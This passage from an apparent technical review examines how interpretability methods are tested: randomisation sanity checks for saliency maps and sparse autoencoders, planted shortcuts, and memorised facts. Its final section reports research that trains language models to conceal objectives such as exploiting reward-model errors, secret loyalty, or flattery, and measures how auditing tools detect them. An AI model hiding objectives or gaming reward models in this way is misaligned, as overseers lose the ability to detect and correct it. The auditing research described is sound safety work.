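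| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a slight change to the pixel would change the class score | Passed |
| GradCAM | The gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
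| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The gradient (or an average of gradients) multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, but the picture remained visible |

The last row shows how much the result can depend on the measure. For these two methods, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but people could still see the bird in the map. The bird stays visible because of the input. In an image of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is. Suppose two pixels inside the digit have the value 1, and randomisation changes their gradients from 0.5 and −0.2 to −0.4 and 0.3. Both signs flip, but a map of absolute values still shows the digit.

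### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in methods other than guided backpropagation. They tested methods that use special rules to pass scores, called "relevance", back through the layers, and all of them failed except DeepLIFT. The methods that failed included common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers had used to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

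Several of these methods share a rule that passes on only positive contributions. If neuron i receives input h_j from neuron j through the weight w_ij, then

**share of i's relevance that goes to j = positive part of w_ij h_j ÷ sum of all the positive contributions to i**

A neuron that receives contributions of 4, 2 and −3 sends two thirds of its relevance to the first source, one third to the second and none to the third.

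Repeating this over many layers averages out the differences between starting points. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. The method starts with relevance (1, 0) to explain the answer "cat" and (0, 1) to explain "dog".

| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
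| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

After five layers the two explanations are nearly the same, so the top layers of the network barely affect the result. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Each layer's rule is a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form C = cγᵀ. Multiplying any vector v by C gives Cv = (γᵀv)c, a multiple of c. The later layers can therefore change only the scale or sign of the map, and software usually removes the scale before displaying it.

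To check this in real networks, they put two unrelated random relevance vectors into a late layer and sent both back towards the input. For nearly all the failing methods, the results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They also used each method to explain a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The failing methods produced almost the same map for both classes (SSIM close to 1), while the other methods' maps had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8.

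DeepLIFT does not converge because its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the interaction prevents convergence. Guided backpropagation fails for a somewhat different reason, since its extra ReLU steps make the backward pass nonlinear. Nie and colleagues (2018) had earlier concluded from a theoretical analysis that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input.

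Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the 2018 software kept the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps the same even after the early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation does ignore the later layers, but the original results made it look independent of the whole network. A bug that stops an explanation from changing gives the same test result as an insensitive method, so a mutation tester needs to check the testing software too.

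*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as representing the input information the network used in its decision rather than a score for each pixel. Some of the maps may well be useful for showing that information, but a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

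### Whether the choice of task causes the failures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model but argue that the original experiments used unsuitable images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should attend to it and a random one may respond mostly to it too. The two networks' maps could then match even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

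In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

**effect of the model on the map of image x = Σ over tasks t of Pr(t | x) × (map from the network trained on t − map from a random network)**

In the added task, half of the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network has to say which ones. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit has a 2/3 chance of coming from the ordinary task and a 1/3 chance of coming from the added one. For guided backpropagation, the difference between maps is about zero on the ordinary task but large on the added one, so the average is not zero and the method passes.

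They also built pictures with two objects. In one set, each picture joined a photograph from one group of classes to a photograph from another, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. After training, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. When the network had random weights, both methods highlighted both halves.

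These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends on the network in some way. They don't refute the finding that it ignores the later layers, because every layer of the comparison network was random and Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers would differ. Their criterion is also very lenient, since a method usually passes if it shows a clear difference on one task. Yona and Greenfeld similarly conclude that a test both methods pass gives no reason to prefer either, and that the requirement may be too weak to separate methods.

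### Whether randomising from the top is a fair test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, started from a contradiction between the results of two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network's weights. But blurring the image patches that these two methods scored highest reduced the network's confidence more than blurring those chosen by gradient-based methods, which suggests that guided backpropagation and LRP had found the pixels that mattered.

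Part of the explanation is that the similarity measure rewards noise. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

**(2 × covariance of A and B + C) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + C)**

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, two identical patches score 1, and two unrelated patches score almost 0. A method that drew fresh random noise every time would therefore get the best possible result, unless the tester also measured false alarms. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do behave rather like noise, so gradient methods may owe some of their good scores to that.

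Binder and colleagues also argue that even a perfect explanation should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can use the grass, so its score should stay near zero. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights give the less active group the larger positive effect on the next neuron is at most about 3%.

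Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier of this type, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. LRP's map hardly changed, which was correct because most of the signal had gone around the randomised layer. Most of the original explanation was still true of the mutant, so a tester who required a completely new map would penalise an accurate method.

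Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but that testers should not use it to rank the methods that pass. This conclusion seems right. They acknowledge that blurring also has a flaw, because it creates images unlike those the network was trained on. Their objections do not undermine Sixt and colleagues' finding of near-identical maps for different classes. Those maps came from intact networks, so neither noise nor surviving activations from a randomised network can explain them.

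### Repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes two modified tests. The first, the Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test (Smooth MPRT), reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It adds slight noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 resulting maps, and compares the averages before and after randomisation. It also starts randomising at the bottom layer, so that fewer of the trained network's activations survive.

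Gradient methods did worse under this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but the effect was modest. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The second, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disordered the pixel scores are, using the entropy of their histogram, before and after randomising the whole network:

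**score = (entropy after − entropy before) ÷ entropy before**

The score is the proportional rise in the map's entropy after the network's weights are randomised, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The idea is that a random network has no clear reasons for its answers, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random scores.

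Both repairs have drawbacks. A histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are, so if a map's high scores moved from the dog to the sofa and the mix of scores stayed the same, Efficient MPRT would not detect the change. Starting the randomisation at the first layer can also hide the fault that Sixt and colleagues found, because a method that ignores only the later layers will still respond when the first layer becomes random.

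### How researchers use the test now

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend the randomisation test for every image attribution method but call it necessary but not sufficient. Their proposed ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions includes the result of at least one such test. Their summary of published results lists guided backpropagation as a failure and integrated gradients as a pass, and has no result for the widely used methods SHAP and LIME.

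Reported results depend heavily on the version of the test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used three versions from Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, to test a method that explains why a network places two items close together or far apart. In the two cascading versions, which randomise layers cumulatively, the correlation between the new and original maps never exceeded 0.30. When layers were randomised one at a time, the median correlation over 11 layers was 0.51, and for one layer it was 0.92. The method may have failed to reflect the change to that layer, or the layer may matter little to the network. Measuring how much the network's outputs changed would help to distinguish these possibilities.

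Another recent example is *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which randomises ten layers chosen at random and scores each method by

**change = 1 − |correlation between the old and new maps|**

This scoring method treats a map as unchanged when all its signs have flipped, and it gives a map of pure noise a score close to 1. Current practice therefore still has the problems that critics described between 2018 and 2022.

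### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and rebuilds each activation x from a few of them:

**x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … , with nearly all the z's equal to zero**

Researchers hope that each direction d stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. There are tens of thousands of features, so they need an automatic way to check this. One language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The *auto-interpretability* score measures how well it predicts this.

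In Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Every weight matrix became random, with the same mean and variance as before |
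| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but each token kept its learned vector |
| Step 0 | They used the model as it was before training |
| Noise control | The model was intact, but each token received a new random vector every time it appeared |

On the largest model, the auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions.

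A random transformer still gives the word "river" a fairly consistent pattern of activation, and a feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe correctly. In the noise control, that regularity disappears because the same word gets a different pattern each time. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separates the versions, the entropy of a feature's activity, which measures how widely the activity is spread over different tokens. It is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but tended to stay lower in the random models.

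Earlier results had been more favourable. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. In 2024, researchers found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because individual concepts, like rare words, already appear sparsely in the text.

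The researchers also suggest, in defence of the autoencoders, that a random network still does something, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may be describing this correctly. The experiment doesn't count against that defence, because it differs slightly from the test for saliency maps. The researchers trained a new autoencoder for each version of the network, so the features did change, but the score people use to judge the features did not.

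### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds each feature's direction. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

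The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Concept probing measures how well a single feature can identify something such as the sentiment of a text, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing the features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

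| Version | Variance explained | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

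No single version of the baseline reaches both 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, the scores the paper's summary cites as matching trained autoencoders (0.72 on both). The two baseline scores come from different versions. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two language models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per version, a difference that is not significant may still be real.

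The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint because its similarity to r is 0.8, yet its similarity to f is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a good deal. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they perform worse, though still surprisingly well.

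The stronger evidence comes from artificial activations, which Korznikov and colleagues built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of the autoencoders themselves.

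### What a pass shows

A method that passes a randomisation test depends on the weights in some way, but it may still miss a small change to them. For example, a method could check a network's accuracy, then return an outline of the image if the accuracy is above chance and random noise otherwise. It would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. It would also return the same outline for every mutant whose accuracy stayed above chance, including one with a planted shortcut that made it classify images by the background instead of the animal.

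A failure is more informative than a pass. If a method's map stays the same when the whole last layer is randomised, there is good reason to expect the method to miss smaller edits to that layer. Sixt and colleagues explain why with a proof for one family of methods.

The test can also serve as one end of a scale. If W is a layer's trained weight matrix and R a random one of similar size, a tester can run the method on a series of mutants with weights

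**(1 − t)W + tR, for values of t from 0 to 1**

and record the smallest t at which the explanation changes by more than it does on control mutants. Comparing this with the smallest t at which the network's outputs change would show whether the method responds before the behaviour does, at the same point, or only once the network has broken down.

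## Testing methods on planted shortcuts, facts and behaviours

Researchers can train a network to rely on something they have chosen, such as a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, instead of randomising its weights. They then know one fact about how the network works and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Most of these studies score the method only on the altered network, so they test whether it finds the planted mechanism, not whether its explanation changes when the mechanism is added.

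These tests also depend on the network using what the researchers planted. If the network ignores the watermark, a saliency map that doesn't highlight the watermark is correct, and counting it as a miss would wrongly penalise the method.

### Birds on skies and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted photographs of birds onto skies and photographs of dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To check that it had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It labelled 97% of these images with the animal paired with that background in training.

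They used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with two references. The first reference puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second reference weights the first by the method's own map of the empty background, and every method scored at least 0.78 on it. A high score on the second reference is weaker evidence, because a method can get one just by mapping the background consistently. VarGrad, one of the two variants, scored 0.075 on the first reference and 0.98 on the second.

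The empty backgrounds show that the network can answer from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same dataset that was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be right. They make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's (2019) *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which uses pairs of models trained so that a feature should matter more to one than to the other. They point out that a model can ignore an added object that predicts the label if the background also predicts it perfectly.

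The 2020 study also planted wrong labels by flipping 10% of the training labels. For each mislabelled image, the researchers compared the network's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The two were similar for every method (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99), so the maps would be little help in finding labelling errors. But it is unclear how many of these similar maps are failures of the method. The network's training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts the wrong labels as correct, the network may have failed to learn up to two thirds of them, and for those images an unchanged map could be correct.

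Fifty-four people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. A map can therefore show the planted cue without leading its reader to reject the model. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly (1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

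### Forcing the network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues designed their own datasets so that a network cannot be accurate without the planted cue. They took photographs of two bird species and gave each photograph a new label, keeping the old one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. Then they altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive one. For a network that ignores the watermark,

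**highest possible expected accuracy = max(r, 1 − r)**

When r = 0.5, the bird is unrelated to the label, so a network that ignores the cue can only guess. Its chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right is less than 1 in 10⁴³. High accuracy therefore proves that the network uses the cue, and the researchers do not need to test it on strange images such as skies without birds.

A network might also call an image negative because the watermark is missing. Zhou and colleagues therefore count importance anywhere the cue could have appeared, and measure

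**share on the cue = sum of |scores| in that region ÷ sum of |scores| in the whole image**

They trained 100 networks on five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, and a vertical stripe of either altered colour or noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these the share should have been close to 1. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by averaging over combinations of features. On average, it put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when the network was responding to its absence.

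One of their experiments comes close to a mutation test. As a network trains and its accuracy rises, it must be relying more on the cue, so the share should rise too. The share rose consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and cue.

The researchers used the same approach on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights as a measure of each word's importance, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The result varied in ten further training runs, and the average over all 11 was 10.3%.

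Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. When Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only one half of each review, some of these models also selected articles from the other half. Those articles didn't help classify the review, so selecting them would mislead a reader about which words mattered.

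### Invented words as shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts by adding invented tokens to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token indicates label 0 and another indicates label 1. In the second, these tokens indicate the label only if a third token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

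To verify the shortcut, the researchers built a test set in which every text contains the shortcut and it alone determines the label. Networks trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that the rest of the text doesn't reveal the label. If a method then ranks other words above the planted tokens, the method is very likely wrong.

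The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. The ranges cover three datasets, and the two-token columns include both versions that need more than one token. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
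| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of each text | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but score them differently. Each word's gradient has hundreds of components, which the tester must reduce to one score, such as their mean or the length of the vector. A vector with just two components, 3 and −3, has a mean of 0 but a length of about 4.2. For BERT, one of these scores gives the best method in the table and the other gives one of the worst.

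Success on one kind of shortcut is also weak evidence of success on another. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but only 35% of the planted tokens in one of the two-token tests. Bastings and colleagues used one training run for each result, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Cues that the user doesn't know about

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can test this directly by adding the watermark to images and checking whether the predictions change. Interpretability would be more useful for finding cues that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images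 of one class.

The researchers checked each network by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the planted class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. They counted a network as "normal" only if less than 10% of its predictions switched for every cue and class. Normal networks make it possible to measure false alarms, because a map that highlights the cue is wrong for these networks.

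The table gives average SSIM scores for hand X-rays with the tag as the cue:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | High |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | Low |
| Tag-reliant and normal networks, both on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | Low |

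Guided backpropagation appears best at finding the tag, but it also highlights the tag when the network does not rely on it. Its maps for the two networks differ less than the gradient's do, which fits its poor record on randomisation tests. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight it whatever the network does.

The last row represents a user who has only images without the tag. A map of such an image can't point to the tag, so some of the failure comes from the choice of images rather than the method. To interpret the gradient's 0.37, a tester would also need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are.

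The blurred background was hard to find even for a user who knew to look for it. TCAV, which tests whether a network's answers depend on a concept the user specifies with examples, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. TCAV was also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate models, and warned half the groups about possible cues. TCAV was the only explanation method that led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively, and it did so only when they had been warned. Warned participants who saw TCAV explanations gave a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for participants who saw no explanations.

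*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that puts all types of explanation on the same scale. The disagreement is partly about how to measure detection, since explanations of two networks can differ without showing a user what is wrong.

### Removing features instead of planting them

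*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a popular test that can look similar but plants no mechanism. The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image, removes the highest-ranked ones, and trains a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues train five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed.

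Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the network had never seen images with missing pixels. But after retraining, the tester is no longer measuring the network that the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore gives more information about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

Suppose a network detects cancer from a watermark, but the tumour would work just as well. A correct map highlights the watermark. ROAR removes the watermark and trains a new network, which learns to use the tumour and is just as accurate, so the correct map gets a bad score. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. They also show that removing features without retraining can fail. If a network answers "yes" when either of two features is present, and an input has both, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the test wrongly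 scores that feature as useless.

Removing pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a new workshop version in 2026) reports that the blurriness of a map biases its ROAR score. ROAR may still be useful for finding informative pixels, but it does not show what the original network uses, so a low score is not evidence that the interpretability method missed a known mechanism.

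### Facts written into chosen weights

A tester who plants a shortcut knows which inputs matter but not which components process them. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) chose which weights a language model could use to memorise a sentence, so they knew the components too. Their INJ benchmark (short for "injection") is the closest published match to a mutation analysis of an interpretability method.

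It edits the MLPs. In each one, every hidden neuron i has an activation hᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, and

**output of the MLP = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …**

so changing vᵢ changes what neuron i contributes. The procedure is:

1. Take one of 156 sentences that define something which became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data is older than that, so they can't have memorised the sentence.
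2. Choose 1% of the vectors at random from all the layers (or 0.1%, in a second version).
3. Train only those vectors on the sentence, with every other weight frozen, until the loss is below 0.05. At that point the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.
4. Give the edited model and the sentence to a localisation method, which scores all the neurons. Select the highest-scoring k% in each layer.
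5. Calculate recall, the share of the edited neurons that the method selected.

Each sentence gets its own copy of the model and its own random choice of vectors. Chang and colleagues tested five methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the sentence rises. Activations multiplies the size of hᵢ by the length of vᵢ. The third method applies integrated gradients to the neurons. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They give every neuron a mask value m, which multiplies its activation, and adjust all the masks together to minimise

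**loss on the sentence + λ × (penalty for the neurons kept)**

Neurons that the model needs for the sentence keep high mask values. Hard Concrete also pushes the masks towards 0 or 1, so that each neuron is either kept or removed.

This table shows recall when the researchers edited 0.1% of the vectors and selected 0.1% of the neurons. Chance would give 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
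|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zero-Out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activations | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, and the researchers edited about 307 (0.1%). Hard Concrete found about 146 of the edited neurons and Zero-Out about 44, while a random choice would usually find none. All the methods do far better than chance, but about half the neurons in even the best selections are wrong. Selecting five times as many neurons raised Hard Concrete's recall on GPT-2 XL to 68%.

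The two methods that adjust all the masks together did much better in the three larger models than those that score neurons separately. Chang and colleagues think this is because scoring neurons separately doesn't capture how they work together. They rank Activations last overall, but that method beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models in this table, so the order of the weaker methods depends on the model. A companion benchmark, which uses text the models had memorised in ordinary training, gave a similar overall ranking.

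Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the edited vectors may not help the model recite the sentence. If the model needs only 200 of the 307, a method that found exactly those 200 would score 65% recall. Recall was higher when they edited 0.1% of the vectors than when they edited 1%, as expected if the model needs a larger share of a smaller set. A tester could check by restoring edited vectors to their old values, singly and in groups, and measuring the loss. Vectors whose restoration never changes the loss should not count as misses.

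Some selections counted as wrong may also be defensible. To recite a new sentence, the model still needs neurons it already had, such as ones that handle grammar. Removing one of these would raise the loss, so identifying it as important with Zero-Out would be correct, even though nobody edited it.

Running each method on the original model with the same sentence would help separate these neurons from the edited ones. INJ lacks both this comparison and control mutants. A control could be a model with a different sentence written into the same weights. If a method selects those weights even when the tester asks about the first sentence, it may be detecting that someone trained them rather than what they store. With these additions and a rule for how much recall counts as detection, INJ would be a complete mutation analysis.

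### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have also planted behaviours in whole language models, without controlling which weights store them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that it conceals. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers first taught the language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them.

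To verify the objective, they tested whether the model also exploited errors it had only been told about. It did, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a version for other researchers in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

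Comparing tools reliably takes more than one model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They combined each of these methods with two ways to train the model not to confess, which made four models per behaviour.

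AuditBench tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, with another language model as the judge. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. AuditBench measures whether a tool helps an investigator name the behaviour. It can't determine whether an explanation of a model's internals is correct, because the tests establish what the models do but not how they do it.

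The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 conditions, for 896 investigations per condition.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
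| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with another AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
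| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: adding a direction meant to make the model more honest to its activations | 22.3% |

The best three tools needed no access to the model's internals. Four others used the internals and, like honesty steering, did worse. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into word predictions, gave little benefit. Activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words, beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A second kind of steering, which pushes the model towards confessing, also beat it on 8.

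Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts, lower than the overall rate for chat alone. In one group trained on documents, the five tools that use model internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they made almost no difference in the matching group trained on transcripts. A single overall score obscures most of these differences, as it does with mutation operators.

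A tool with a low success rate may still have found useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

The choice of inputs matters here too, because the sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles all read the model's activations on 50 generic questions. If a secret loyalty affects the activations only when a conversation turns to politics, these methods may miss it, just as a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

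AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. An agent that always listed ten common faults of language models would sometimes succeed without learning anything about the model. The agent's results with chat alone provide a baseline for comparing tools, but they don't show how many successes are lucky guesses. A tester could measure that by running the agent on the original Llama and counting how often its ten guesses include each of the 14 behaviours.

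## Altering the explanation to test the score that judges it

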